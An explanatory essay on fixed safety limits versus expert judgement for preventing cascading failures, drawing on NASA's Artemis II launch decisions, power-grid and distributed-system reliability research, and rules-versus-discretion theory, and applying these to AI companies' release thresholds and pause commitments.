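# Fixed safety limits and expert judgement as guards against cascading failure

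## Two ways to decide whether a system is safe to run

In many engineered systems, the failure of one part can bring down the rest. There are two main ways to decide whether such a system may run. An organisation can set a limit in advance and stop the system whenever a measurement passes it, or it can ask experienced people what they expect to happen and act on their answer. Nuclear plants, airlines, power grids and hospitals use both. Since about 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have faced the same choice.

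NASA used both methods on the same rocket within six weeks in early 2026. The Space Launch System was due to carry four astronauts around the Moon on the Artemis II mission, and on 2 February launch teams in Florida fuelled it for a practice countdown. Hydrogen leaked at the joint where the launch platform's fuel line meets the rocket. NASA's limit for such a leak was a hydrogen concentration of 16%. When the reading reached that limit, the team stopped the flow and reversed it, according to Axios' *Fuel leak pushes NASA's Artemis II launch* (2026), and the leak decreased. It jumped again later, when the tank came up to pressure. The ground launch sequencer, the automatic system that runs the last minutes of the count, then stopped the countdown with 5 minutes 15 seconds to go, according to Dinner's *NASA had 3 years to fix fuel leaks* (2026). NASA gave up its February launch dates.

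The limit worked even though nobody yet understood the leak. NASA had run many tests on these fittings since its previous launch in 2022, and John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, admitted that the leak "caught us off guard". If the decision had depended on what the engineers expected of the seal that morning, they would have expected it to hold.

In March the managers had to decide whether to launch with the crew aboard, and they could not do so from a gauge reading. The hardest item was the heat shield. A similar shield had returned from the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022 with divots and cracks, so NASA changed the capsule's re-entry path. In *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*, Wattles reported on the two-day review at which managers weighed this and every other issue. Honeycutt paused for objections, and nobody raised any. A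 NASA official told reporters, including Michigan Public (2026), that "all the teams polled 'go'". Although NASA had put the chance of losing the capsule on Artemis I at 1 in 125, Honeycutt would not give a probability of losing the crew. Honeycutt said such figures involve guesswork, and this would be only the rocket's second flight.

Two former astronauts outside that room had disagreed. Scientific American reported that Charles Camarda objected to flying the shield with a crew before an uncrewed test of the new path, while Danny Olivas thought NASA had done enough. An independent review team needed weeks to understand the problem fully, even with help from NASA's engineers, according to The Planetary Society's *What's keeping the Artemis astronauts safe?* The crew launched on 1 April and splashed down on 10 April. NASA (2026) found much less damage to the shield than in 2022.

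### The basic terms

NASA's 16% limit is a bright-line rule, which is set in advance and requires a particular action whenever a stated measurement or event occurs, without anyone weighing the individual case. A lift whose motor cuts out when it is overloaded works the same way. The threshold is the measured value at which the rule takes effect, 16% for the hydrogen and perhaps 630 kilograms for the lift.

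Expert judgement is a decision by experienced people who weigh everything they know about the case. For example, a structural engineer might inspect a cracked balcony and decide whether anyone may stand on it. Pooled judgement combines the estimates or verdicts of several experts by averaging, weighting, voting or discussion. Three engineers might separately estimate how many years a bridge cable has left, and the bridge's owner might take the average. NASA's review used discussion and then a poll.

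A cascade is a sequence in which one failure makes further failures more likely, so that damage spreads beyond its origin. On a power grid, for example, one line trips and its current shifts to neighbouring lines, which then overheat and trip too. How far a cascade spreads depends heavily on its propagation rate, which is the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. Several supposedly independent parts can also fail for one shared reason, without any of them setting off the others. This is called a common-cause failure.

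A bright line must specify both a measurement and the action it requires, and many so-called limits lack one or the other. In *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, Özcan compared AI with the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, and developers usually test for predefined conditions. AI developers mostly watched for a loosely defined condition, which might or might not lead to a loosely defined response. Such a policy is written down but still relies on expert judgement.

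### How rules and judgement mix

Even the hydrogen limit involves a good deal of judgement. During preparations for Artemis I, operations on the same type of rocket stopped when hydrogen passed 4%, according to the Clean Hydrogen Partnership's European incident database entry, *hydrogen leak delaying launch space rocket*. NASA later raised the limit to 16%. Launch director Charlie Blackwell-Thompson explained in a briefing covered by Aerospace America that an outside agency had introduced hydrogen to find out when it would ignite, and it did not ignite at 16%. The reliability of that limit depends on how closely the experiment resembled the fuelled rocket on its pad, and Honeycutt conceded that tests of these fittings can reproduce only part of the real conditions.

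Judgement can also decide whether a fixed limit has been crossed. Under NASA's weather rules for the space shuttle, fuelling could not begin if the forecast chance of lightning was above 20%. A forecaster supplied that figure, so revising it from 25% to 15% would have lifted the ban without changing the rule. According to Space Launch Delta 45's *Launch Forecast FAQs*, officers in the military unit that forecasts for Cape Canaveral now estimate the chance that weather will break a launch rule by combining measurements, climate records and computer models with local knowledge and experience.

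A one-way override lets people use their judgement to stop something the rules allow, but not to allow something the rules forbid. The lightning rules at American launch ranges have included one, called the "Good Sense Rule". It lets the launch team hold for a weather hazard that none of the specific rules covers, but not launch when the weather violates a rule. Compared with using the rules alone, a one-way override can reduce the number of dangerous launches but never increase it. It can also stop more safe launches, but never fewer. A two-way override could improve both results or worsen both, depending on who holds it and what pressure they are under.

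### Misses and false alarms

Every way of deciding produces some misses, which let a dangerous system run, and some false alarms, which stop a safe one. An example with invented numbers shows how the two trade off. Suppose developers propose 1,000 releases, of which 10 are dangerous, and a rule stops 80% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones.

| | Dangerous releases (10) | Safe releases (990) |
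|---|---|---|
| Rule stops the release | 8 | about 50 (false alarms) |
| Rule lets it through | 2 (misses) | about 940 |

The rule cuts the share of dangerous releases among those that go ahead from 1% to about 0.2%, but only 8 of its roughly 58 stops are warranted. People who work under it will repeatedly see it hold up safe releases, and will be tempted to conclude that it is useless.

Suppose the rule's owners tighten the threshold so that it stops 9 of the dangerous releases and 15% of the safe ones, again an invented figure. This catches one more dangerous release but adds about 99 false alarms, so it is worth doing only if a miss does more than 99 times the harm of a false alarm. No measurement of the system yields that ratio. Someone has to decide how much delay to accept to prevent a given amount of harm, whether a rule or a panel makes the final call. Comparing the two also requires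 both error rates, because a panel that stops every release has no misses but stops all the safe releases too.

False alarms are a real burden, though they are hard to count. McNamara, Roeder and Merceret (2010) wrote in *The 2009 update to the Lightning Launch Commit Criteria* that the lightning rules may have become the leading weather cause of delayed and cancelled launches at Cape Canaveral. Nobody knows how many of those rockets would have flown through unharmed, because stopping a launch removes the chance to find out. The same is true of NASA's February stop. Hydrogen at 16% had failed to ignite in the tests, so a reading slightly above the limit may well have posed no danger.

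### Why cascades make the choice harder

If leaking hydrogen burns, Honeycutt told reporters, the result can be "a small flame that can't sustain itself, or something much worse". Both outcomes start with the same fault but differ in how far the trouble spreads, so the sum above can't use a single value for the harm from a miss.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 99 misses in 100 cost $1 million each and the other sets off a cascade that costs $10 billion. The average miss then costs about $101 million. For an engineer who has lived through fifty misses, there is a 60% chance that none of them set off a cascade. That engineer may reasonably believe that a miss costs about $1 million, roughly a hundredth of the true average.

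Large cascades are also too rare for anyone to learn much from outcomes. Both flights of the Space Launch System brought the capsule home, but even if the chance of losing it had been 1 in 10 on each flight, the probability of two safe returns would have been 81%. To show from flights alone that the risk is no higher than 1 in 125, at the usual 95% level of confidence, NASA would need about 373 flights in a row without a loss. The safe return of Artemis II is therefore weak evidence on whether the managers or their critics estimated the risk better. The condition of the shield is more useful, because engineers could compare it with their ground tests, and the two agreed.

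When feedback is scarce, experts cannot correct their sense of the odds, and the people responsible for a rule cannot check whether its threshold is in the right place. A rule does have an advantage where the first step of a cascade is easy to reproduce. For example, an agency can try to ignite hydrogen many times, even though it cannot blow up hundreds of fuelled rockets to see how the fire spreads.

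### The dispute among AI developers

On 30 November 2026, two leading AI companies proposed limits on their own field. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people, though *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) noted that the company did not say where the first limit would be or who would check it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a pause but asked for legal speed limits, nine months after Amodei's company, Anthropic, dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. Judgement inside the two companies is also divided. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees no longer believe the strongest unreleased models can be released safely.

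A frontier safety framework is an AI company's published policy on which model capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability, described in the framework, that calls for stronger safeguards or a halt. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) contrasts this with a threshold for risk itself, which companies did not seem to use at the time. It also distinguishes thresholds that feed directly into a decision from those that do so indirectly. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

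Safeguards for AI also mix fixed limits with judgement, as those at the launch pad do. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic will try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable. The length of the wait is fixed, but someone has to judge whether a model advances the frontier. OpenAI prefers a numerical measure, how well a model predicts text, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, pointed out that this number does not depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

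### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence on rules and judgement comes from very different places, and most of it answers only part of the question.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | The conditions under which a limit would catch a cascade in time | Whether a real system meets those conditions |
| Laboratory experiments | Which features of a problem lead people to misjudge it | Whether experienced staff make the same errors at work |
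| Trials | Whether fixed criteria or experts do better on the same sort of case | Much about disasters too rare to occur during the trial |
| Forecasting records | How well experts' stated probabilities match what happened | Accuracy on events that almost never happen |
| Operating records | How an industry fared over years under its limits | How much of the result came from the limits, and how much from better design or training |
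| Accident investigations | The order of events, and where a rule or a person failed | How often the same conduct ended well |
| AI release decisions | What developers promised and what they then did | Whether a release that went well was safe or lucky |

A further weakness of AI release decisions is that outsiders see little of what they are based on. The research group METR had unusually wide access when it examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations even for the people who saw it.

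## How failures spread, and what a limit can detect

A fixed limit can stop a cascade only if something measurable changes before the damage spreads. Reliability mathematics helps show which measurements give that warning. The simplest calculations assume parts fail independently, so they are badly inaccurate when parts share a weakness or overload one another.

### Parts in series and in parallel

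Parts are in series when the system needs every one of them to work, like the bulbs in an old string of Christmas lights. If they fail independently, the chance that the system works is the product of the chances that each part works. A system of 100 parts, each 99.9% reliable, works about 90% of the time. A system of 1,000 such parts works about 37% of the time, even though every part would pass a fairly strict test.

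Parts are in parallel when any one of them is enough to do the job. If they fail independently, the chance that they all fail is the product of their individual chances. Suppose a reactor has two independent channels that can each shut it down, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. Both will fail on the same demand once in a million demands. Confirming that rate by trial at 95% confidence would take about 3 million demands without a double failure, so engineers calculate it from tests of single channels. The calculated rate is reliable only if the channels are independent.

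### Failures with a shared cause

Common-cause failures break the assumption that two redundant channels fail independently. For instance, one wrong calibration procedure can disable both. Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that the nuclear industry has led the work on this problem, and that its first guideline for modelling such failures dates from 1975.

The usual correction is the beta factor. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) credits it to Fleming and describes it as still the default model in standards such as IEC 61508, which covers safety-related electronics. The method divides each channel's failures into independent failures and shared failures, which disable the whole group. Beta is the fraction that are shared. If beta is 10%, a channel that fails once in 1,000 demands suffers a shared failure once in 10,000, so both channels fail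 together at least that often.

| Beta | Two channels both fail | Three channels all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 9,900 | about 1 in 10,000 |

With beta at 10%, adding a second channel makes the system about ten times safer, whereas the calculation that assumed independent failures gave a factor of 1,000. A third channel adds almost nothing. Cutting beta to 1%, by separating the channels or building them differently from each other, would improve safety far more.

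Beta is typically 1% to 10% for well-designed equipment, and higher where the parts share their surroundings, design or maintenance. To choose a value for a particular plant, *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) uses a checklist in which an assessor grades a system from A to E under eight headings, turns the grades into points and divides the sum by 51,000. Straight As, the worst result, give a beta of 0.3, and straight Es give 0.001. For the two reactor channels, those values mean a double failure every 3,300 demands or every 500,000. The checklist is more structured than asking an engineer for a number, but choosing the grades still takes an engineer's judgement.

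A limit on each channel's failure rate does not help to find beta, because a channel can fail once in 1,000 demands whatever the share of common causes. The evidence is in records of how often the channels fail together. With beta at 10%, about one failure event in 19 disables both channels, so it may take dozens of failures before the pattern is clear. Analysts at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) act before then. When a lapse in a plant's performance affects one component, they also raise the estimated probability that its whole group will fail. In the agency's experience, the potential for such shared failures is often a substantial part of the risk.

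### Cascades as a branching process

In a cascade, the failure of one part can cause others to fail. A branching process can describe this, with each failure causing a random number of further failures until no new failures occur. Dobson and Carreras (2010) point out that researchers used such models for family trees, cosmic rays and epidemics long before anyone applied them to cascading failure.

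If the propagation rate is r, one initial failure causes r further failures on average, those cause r² between them, and the expected total is 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on. When r is below 1, this sum equals 1/(1 − r). The total is 2 when r is 0.5, 10 when r is 0.9 and 20 when r is 0.95, so a small rise in r adds many failures when r is already close to 1.

However, the average is a poor guide to what people will experience. The table below uses a Poisson distribution, the standard choice for counts of independent events, for the number of further failures each failure causes.

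| Propagation rate r | Average total failures | Chance that the first failure is the only one | Chance of 100 or more failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | less than 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | 1.7% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 39% | 4.1% |
| 1 | no finite average | 37% | 8% |

When r is 0.95, more than half of all cascades stop after one or two failures, but a few very long ones bring the average up to 20. Long cascades are more likely at this value because the expected number of failures in each generation shrinks slowly, taking 13 or 14 generations to halve. When r is 0.5, it halves every generation, so a cascade is very unlikely to reach 100 failures. When r is exactly 1, the expected number does not shrink at all, and the chance of a cascade of exactly k failures falls roughly in proportion to 1/k^1.5 once k is large. This distribution has a heavy tail, since doubling k divides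 the probability by only about 2.8, however large k already is.

An operator who judges the system by its everyday faults would find it hard to tell 0.9 from 0.95. The first failure spreads no further in 41% of cases at 0.9 and 39% at 0.95, but cascades of 100 or more failures are over twice as common at 0.95.

### Why every part can pass while the system is close to the edge

In *A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure* (2005), Dobson, Carreras and Newman worked out how r can depend on load. Their example has 1,000 identical parts, each with a random load between a minimum and its limit of 1. A disturbance adds 0.0004 to the load on every part. Any part pushed above 1 fails, and each failure adds another 0.0004 to the load on the rest. This repeats until a round passes with no failures.

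The number of parts loaded just below the limit determines r. If the average load is 0.6, the loads range from 0.2 to 1, a span of 0.8. An extra 0.0004 pushes 0.0004/0.8 of the parts over the limit, which is half a part in 1,000, so r is about 0.5. If the average load is 0.8, the same number of parts are spread over a span of only 0.4, so r is 1. At an average of 0.9, the span is 0.2 and r is 2.

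The size of the cascades depended strongly on the average load. At an average load of 0.6, large cascades were very unlikely. At 0.8, the distribution of cascade sizes had a heavy tail with an exponent of about 1.4, close to the 1.5 expected from the branching process. At 0.9, there was an 80% chance that all 1,000 parts would fail and a 14% chance that none would, so even that system could have survived a disturbance or two and looked sound.

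In all three systems, every part was within its limit before the disturbance, so an inspector who checked the parts one by one would have passed them all. Looking at the most heavily loaded part would not have helped either, since its load was just under 1 in each system.

A stricter limit on each part makes cascades less frequent but does little to limit how far they spread. If a rule kept every load below 0.99, this particular disturbance would cause no failures. A disturbance big enough to use up that margin would still start much the same cascade as before, because r, which controls how far a cascade spreads, depends on how tightly the loads crowd together and not on the gap above them. Controlling r requires a limit on the whole system. In this model, capping the average load at 0.7 would hold r to about 0.67.

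Limits on single parts can even help a failure spread. When a power line exceeds its limit, protective equipment disconnects it, and Dobson and colleagues count such a line as failed. Disconnecting the line protects it from damage but shifts its power to other lines, some of them far away. A heavily loaded line also shifts more power when it fails. The model leaves out this effect because it keeps each transfer at 0.0004.

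### The N-1 criterion

Grid planners use a rule that covers interactions between parts. Under the N-1 criterion, a grid with N elements must survive the loss of any one of them without overloading the others. Planners remove one line at a time in a computer model, recalculate where the power would flow and check every remaining line for overloads. The criterion is a bright-line rule because planners must change something if the calculation shows any overload.

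In the branching model, N-1 requires the first failure to have no offspring. It does not cover two elements failing together, and extending it to simultaneous failures soon becomes impractical. A grid of 1,000 elements has 1,000 single losses to check, but 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples.

Multiple losses matter because failures in a storm are not independent. Using historical outage records, Dobson, Carrington and colleagues found in *Exploring Cascading Outages and Weather via Processing Historic Data* (2017) that bad weather significantly raises outage rates and interacts with cascading.

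Engineers design grids to withstand the failures they expect, so the sequences that still cause large blackouts tend to be unusual. Dobson, Carreras and Newman noted that investigators can need months to establish what happened in a large blackout, even with complete records and simulations. A planner could hardly have put such a sequence on a checklist beforehand.

### How a growing grid responds to its safety rules

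An N-1 test describes the grid as it is today. Over the years demand grows, owners add capacity, and power flows shift to use the new capacity. *Long-Term Effect of the n-1 Criterion on Cascading Line Outages* (Ren, Dobson and Carreras, 2008) compares this with widening a road. Congestion falls at first, but more drivers may then choose the road until it is as crowded as before.

According to *Complex Systems Analysis of Series of Blackouts* (2007), two opposing pressures pull grids towards the critical load, where r is about 1. A grid well below that load has few blackouts, so it makes economic sense to load it more heavily, while blackouts on a grid well above it force the owners to invest. A simple simulation confirmed that these pressures can bring a grid to the critical point and produce the heavy tail.

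If that account is right, a safety measure can backfire. Carreras and three co-workers began studying this in 2003 with a simulated grid that keeps growing, and Newman, Carreras and colleagues extended the work in *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*. In some cases, measures that reduced the number of small blackouts made large ones more frequent. A plausible reason is that small blackouts prompt upgrades, so with fewer small blackouts a grid can drift closer to its limits before anyone acts.

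Ren and colleagues used the same kind of simulation to test N-1. They started from a standard test grid with 118 connection points, modelled on part of an old American network. Before each disturbance they raised demand by 0.005%, equivalent to 1.8% a year at one disturbance a day. Lines failed at random, overloaded lines could fail in turn, and the simulation recorded how much demand went unserved. They ran 50,000 disturbances and took their statistics from the last 30,000, after the grid had settled into a steady pattern.

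They then compared two policies. Under N-1, they checked the ten most severe single-line losses before every disturbance and strengthened any line that would overload. Under the alternative, they waited for a cascade to cut off customers and then strengthened the lines that had failed in it.

The policies produced almost the same distribution of blackout sizes, except that N-1 led to fewer small ones. N-1 used about four times as much line capacity for each megawatt served. Under N-1, 11.4% of disturbances still cut off some demand, and the largest likely cascade cut off about 20% of demand. If cost is proportional to the power lost, the larger cascades carried more than twice the risk of the smaller ones.

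A longer checklist did not change this much. Extending it from one severe loss to ten greatly reduced the number of small cascades, but extending it from ten to fifty barely changed the distribution.

These results do not justify dropping N-1. Real grid companies use both policies together, and the simulation left out voltage collapse, faulty protective equipment and human error. It also did not compare N-1 with having no reliability policy. It does suggest that a grid can comply with N-1 for decades and still have large blackouts, so a clean compliance record is weak evidence about its risk of the worst blackouts.

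A more flexible policy has not clearly done better than N-1. Ren and colleagues describe an earlier comparison in which Zima and Andersson instead adjusted generation to minimise the estimated risk of follow-on failures. This adjustment slightly reduced the probability of medium-sized blackouts.

### Overloads that outlast their trigger

A temporary problem can overload a large computer service, and the overload can continue after the problem has gone. In *Metastable failures in distributed systems*, Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) called this a metastable failure. Neither a branching process with r below 1 nor a test of each part would predict it.

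The best-known type is the retry storm. Programs that use a service usually send a request again if no answer comes within a set time. During a surge, the server falls behind, requests time out, and the repeats join the queue. If this goes on long enough, the server can remain behind even after the surge ends, because it is busy answering repeats of requests it has already dealt with.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues reproduced this in a small simulation in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026). Their server could handle 35 requests per time step and received 30 new ones, and every unanswered request was sent again after four steps. The system soon recovered from one surge. After another, the backlog grew without end and useful work collapsed, even though new requests had returned to 30 per step. An alarm on the number of new requests would have stopped at that point, while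 the service was still down.

The fault lay in how the two components interacted. Each one's behaviour was reasonable on its own, because retrying is a good response to a lost message and a server is meant to work through its queue.

There is a limit that prevents such failures, and engineers can calculate it before any have happened. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, proved that a service always recovers once the trigger has gone if its normal load stays below

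normal capacity ÷ (largest multiplication of load × largest reduction of capacity).

If a service can handle 3,000 requests a second and each program may retry twice, retries can at most triple the load. The service is therefore safe below 1,000 requests a second, provided nothing also reduces its capacity. With unlimited retries, no load is safe. Farahbakhsh's simulated server ran at 86% of capacity with no cap on retries, so it was well outside the safe region. By contrast, Huang and colleagues describe a database cluster that ran at 10% to 30% of capacity and recovered by itself once a very large trigger ended.

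This limit can leave two-thirds of the machines' capacity idle. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can answer 300 requests a second. Adding a cache, a fast store of recent answers, lets the service accept 3,000 if the cache handles 90% of them. If the cache fails, the database receives ten times what it can handle, requests time out, and the cache may never refill. Staying safe without the cache would mean accepting only 300 requests, which defeats the purpose of having one. Operators therefore run in the vulnerable range all the time, and how far into it they go is, in the paper's words, "a best guess". Charapko (2024) argued in *It Is OK to Be Metastable* that staying out of that range is sometimes impossible.

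Weakening the feedback can have fewer drawbacks than limiting the load. In Farahbakhsh's simulation, making programs wait longer after each failed attempt eliminated the failure but slowed answers. Serving new requests before repeats could eliminate it without that delay.

Some metastable failures do not involve retries, so capping retries cannot prevent them all. At Twitter, a test at peak load set off a different feedback loop. Longer queues filled the servers' memory, the servers spent more time clearing it, and the queues grew longer still. The share of jobs that succeeded kept falling until engineers had cut the load far enough, then stayed below target for many minutes until the service restarted.

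Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports. Counting the one at Twitter, they identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations. At least 4 of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services in a decade were of this kind. Retries sustained more than half of the failures they studied, and engineers' errors, such as faulty configurations, helped trigger about 45%. The longest failure lasted over three days. Companies publish mainly their serious incidents, often with few details, so these figures are weak evidence of how common metastable failures are overall. The cases do show how hard recovery is. Engineers reduced the load in over half of them, but could not know how far to reduce it without understanding the feedback.

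Bronson and colleagues called metastable failures outliers because nothing in the past points to their possibility, so a company's experience gives little warning before its first one. Calculation may give more warning. In *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (2025), Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues combined queueing theory with simulations to predict when an example service becomes vulnerable. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) examines which queue sizes, traffic rates and retry policies make a retry storm possible.

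### How well the models fit real outages

In their cascade model, Dobson, Carreras and Newman assumed identical parts, ignored the time between failures and spread each failed part's load evenly over the rest. They said the model was much too simple to represent a real blackout. Later work has relaxed some of these assumptions. *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation* (2009) allows the extra load to fall unevenly and to depend on which part failed. For large systems, the solution is still a kind of branching process.

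Blackout sizes in North American records have a heavy tail with an exponent between 1 and 2, a range that includes the branching model's 1.5. The type of simulation Ren and colleagues used also roughly reproduces the shape of the observed distribution. These matches are only modest support for the models, because the range is wide and several quite different models of blackouts also produce heavy tails.

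Measuring r directly is a better test. In principle, this needs only a list of outages and a way to tell which ones caused others. If 1,000 initial outages lead to 250 more, then each of the 1,250 outages caused 0.2 others on average, so r is 0.2. Researchers can include the many small cascades that no customer notices, which gives them far more data than blackouts alone. Ren and Dobson (2008) did this in *Using Transmission Line Outage Data to Estimate Cascading Failure Propagation*, with nine years of records from a grid of about 200 lines. Dobson and Carreras did the same with a larger set, counting every cascade of automatic line outages whether or not anyone lost power.

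A grid company could in theory set a threshold for r and act when the estimate passed it, but the estimate responds slowly. If the true value were 0.9, a hundred cascades would be enough to estimate it only to within about 0.06, too imprecise to distinguish it reliably from 0.95. The true value also changes with load and weather. On a hot afternoon with the lines near their limits, an operator needs to know r for that afternoon, but a nine-year average combines it with thousands of quieter ones.

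## Arguments for and against fixing the decision in advance

Engineers who know which measurement would warn of a cascade still have to decide whether to commit in advance to acting on it. Lawyers, philosophers and economists have argued about such commitments for decades. Most of their examples come from courts, public spending and banking, so their arguments may not carry over to systems in which one failure spreads to others.

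### The cost of deciding early or late

Legal scholars distinguish rules from standards. A ban on driving above 100 km/h is a rule, because lawmakers set the limit in advance. A ban on driving too fast for the conditions is a standard, because a police officer or a court decides how fast was too fast on a particular trip.

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of the two. Both require someone to work out what conduct is safe. Lawmakers do most of that work once, when they write a rule, whereas drivers and courts repeat some of it each time they apply a standard. Rules are therefore cheaper when similar cases come up often, and standards are cheaper when cases are rare or very different from one another. For example, if a rule costs $1 million to research and write, and each expert review costs $20,000 more than reading a gauge, the rule pays for itself after 50 decisions.

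Kaplow's argument depends on how often someone must decide whether to run the system, so the rarity of cascades does not in itself favour judgement. Launch teams check for hydrogen every time they fuel a rocket, and grid operators compare power flows with their limits all day. These decisions are frequent and similar, which favours rules. AI companies release their most capable models only a few times a year, and each model differs from the last, so the argument gives rules less support there.

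Cascades also weaken one of the main arguments for standards. A court can apply a standard after the harm, and the prospect of paying damages encourages people to take care beforehand. That incentive is weak if a cascade would do more damage than the responsible company could pay for. Experts must then apply the standard before the system runs, and sometimes there is no time. For example, experts could not have conferred in the last minutes of NASA's February countdown, which the launch sequencer ran.

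### Errors that a rule accepts on purpose

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), described rules as generalisations that people follow even when doing so does not serve the rule's purpose. A minimum driving age of 17, for example, is meant to keep immature drivers off the road. It is over-inclusive because it bars some careful 16-year-olds, and under-inclusive because it admits some reckless 30-year-olds. If officials made an exception whenever the age limit seemed wrong, they would be judging each driver's maturity, and the limit would have no effect.

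The argument for accepting a fixed rule's errors is that the people who grant exceptions also make mistakes. If their mistakes would do more harm than the rule's errors, they should follow the rule even when it looks wrong to them.

This can happen in the invented example of 1,000 releases, where the rule stopped 8 dangerous releases and about 50 safe ones. Suppose managers review those stops well and allow 45 of the safe releases and only 2 of the dangerous ones. If each delay costs $100,000, they save $4.5 million. If they believe from experience that a miss costs $1 million, they will think the two misses cost $2 million, less than half of what they saved. But if the true average is $101 million because a few misses set off cascades, two misses cost $202 million on average.

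If a miss really cost $1 million, the managers would be right to grant the exceptions. The argument also doesn't address under-inclusion, which in this example means the 2 dangerous releases that the rule let through. A one-way override, which lets people add stops but not remove them, could catch some of those releases while leaving the 58 stops in place.

### Promises that are worth breaking later

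Economists once had a strong objection to binding policymakers in advance. *Rules versus discretion in monetary policy* recounts that until 1977 discretion seemed at least as good as any rule, because a policymaker with discretion could still choose to do what the rule required.

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) showed that a government can do better by committing to a decision in advance than by making the best choice at each point. One of its examples is a flood plain where it would be better for nobody to build. Suppose that living there is worth $20 million to the residents, that floods would cost them $50 million, and that levees would cost taxpayers $30 million. Once the houses exist, the government should build the levees, since $30 million is less than $50 million. People foresee this, so they build the houses, and the country spends $30 million for a benefit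 of $20 million. If the government could bind itself never to build levees, nobody would move there and the country would be $10 million better off.

The mathematics has two periods. People act first, choosing x₁, and the government then chooses its policy, π₂. By that time x₁ is in the past, so the government treats it as fixed. The best plan made at the start would also take account of this term:

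(effect of π₂ on x₁) × (effect of x₁ on society's welfare, both directly and through later behaviour)

Choosing the best action at each moment gives the best overall result only if people's early decisions don't depend on what they expect the government to do, or if changes in those decisions don't affect welfare.

Kydland and Prescott's policymakers do worse than they would under a binding rule, even though they know what their actions will do and consider the whole future.

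An AI company that promises to halt at a capability threshold could face the same problem. By the time a model crosses the threshold, the company has already paid to train it and competitors may be close behind, so release can look like the best choice. If the staff who build safeguards expect that, they have less reason to finish them in time. The argument applies only when somebody anticipates the decision. Expecting NASA to tolerate hydrogen leaks does not in itself make them more likely, but a contractor who expects this may take less care over the seals.

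Binding rules can be harsh. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* gives the example of a river that seldom floods but then sweeps away people's homes. A strict ban on bailouts would leave the victims without help, even though helping them is desirable after the flood.

A promise may also be credible without a binding rule. Stokey (2003), in *Rules vs. Discretion After Twenty-Five Years*, explains that concern for their reputation can lead policymakers with full discretion to keep their promises, provided the situation keeps recurring and people care enough about the future. Reputation works less well for rare cascades, because a company may never face the same decision twice and outsiders may not know that it broke its promise.

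A measurement that outsiders can check is sometimes better than one that tracks the hazard more closely. Stokey discusses a central bank that wants to control inflation and can either fix its exchange rate, which everyone can see, or target the growth of money, which the public cannot observe directly. If the bank can bind itself, it should choose whichever keeps inflation steadier. But if it relies on its reputation, it may do better with the exchange rate, even if inflation then varies somewhat more, because people can tell at once whether it has kept its word. Similarly, an AI company might earn more trust from a fixed waiting period that outsiders can verify than from a more informative test whose results only its staff see.

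Stokey also gives a simpler reason for rules, which is that some officials will be short-sighted. A well-designed rule restrains them a great deal and changes the decisions of far-sighted officials only slightly. But the rule must be hard to change. A company's published policy gives less protection than a law because the company can withdraw it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause unilaterally.

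### Simple rules and scarce data

Rules can also be more accurate than methods that use much more information. Haldane and Madouros, then at the Bank of England, argued this about bank regulation in *The dog and the frisbee* (2012). The title refers to how a dog can catch a frisbee without using physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant.

They compared two ways to measure a bank's capital, the owners' money that absorbs its losses. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio divides capital by total assets after multiplying each asset by a weight for its risk. A bank with $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets has a leverage ratio of 4%. If half its assets are government bonds with a weight of zero and the rest have a weight of 100%, its risk-weighted ratio is 8%.

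Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks that each had over $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006. During the financial crisis, 37 of them failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, their leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower than the survivors', a statistically significant difference, but their risk-weighted capital ratios did not differ significantly.

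The result reversed for 8,500 mostly small American banks, of which 442 failed. Among these banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros suggested that detailed weights may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to measure. They also raised the possibility that American banks had responded to an existing minimum leverage ratio by buying riskier assets.

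Why would ignoring information ever help? Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, explain it by dividing the error of a prediction into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far a method's answers are from the truth on average. Variance is how much those answers change from one sample of data to another, and noise is the error that no method can remove. A simple rule tends to have more bias because it leaves things out. A complex model has more quantities to estimate, so its variance can be very large when data are scarce.

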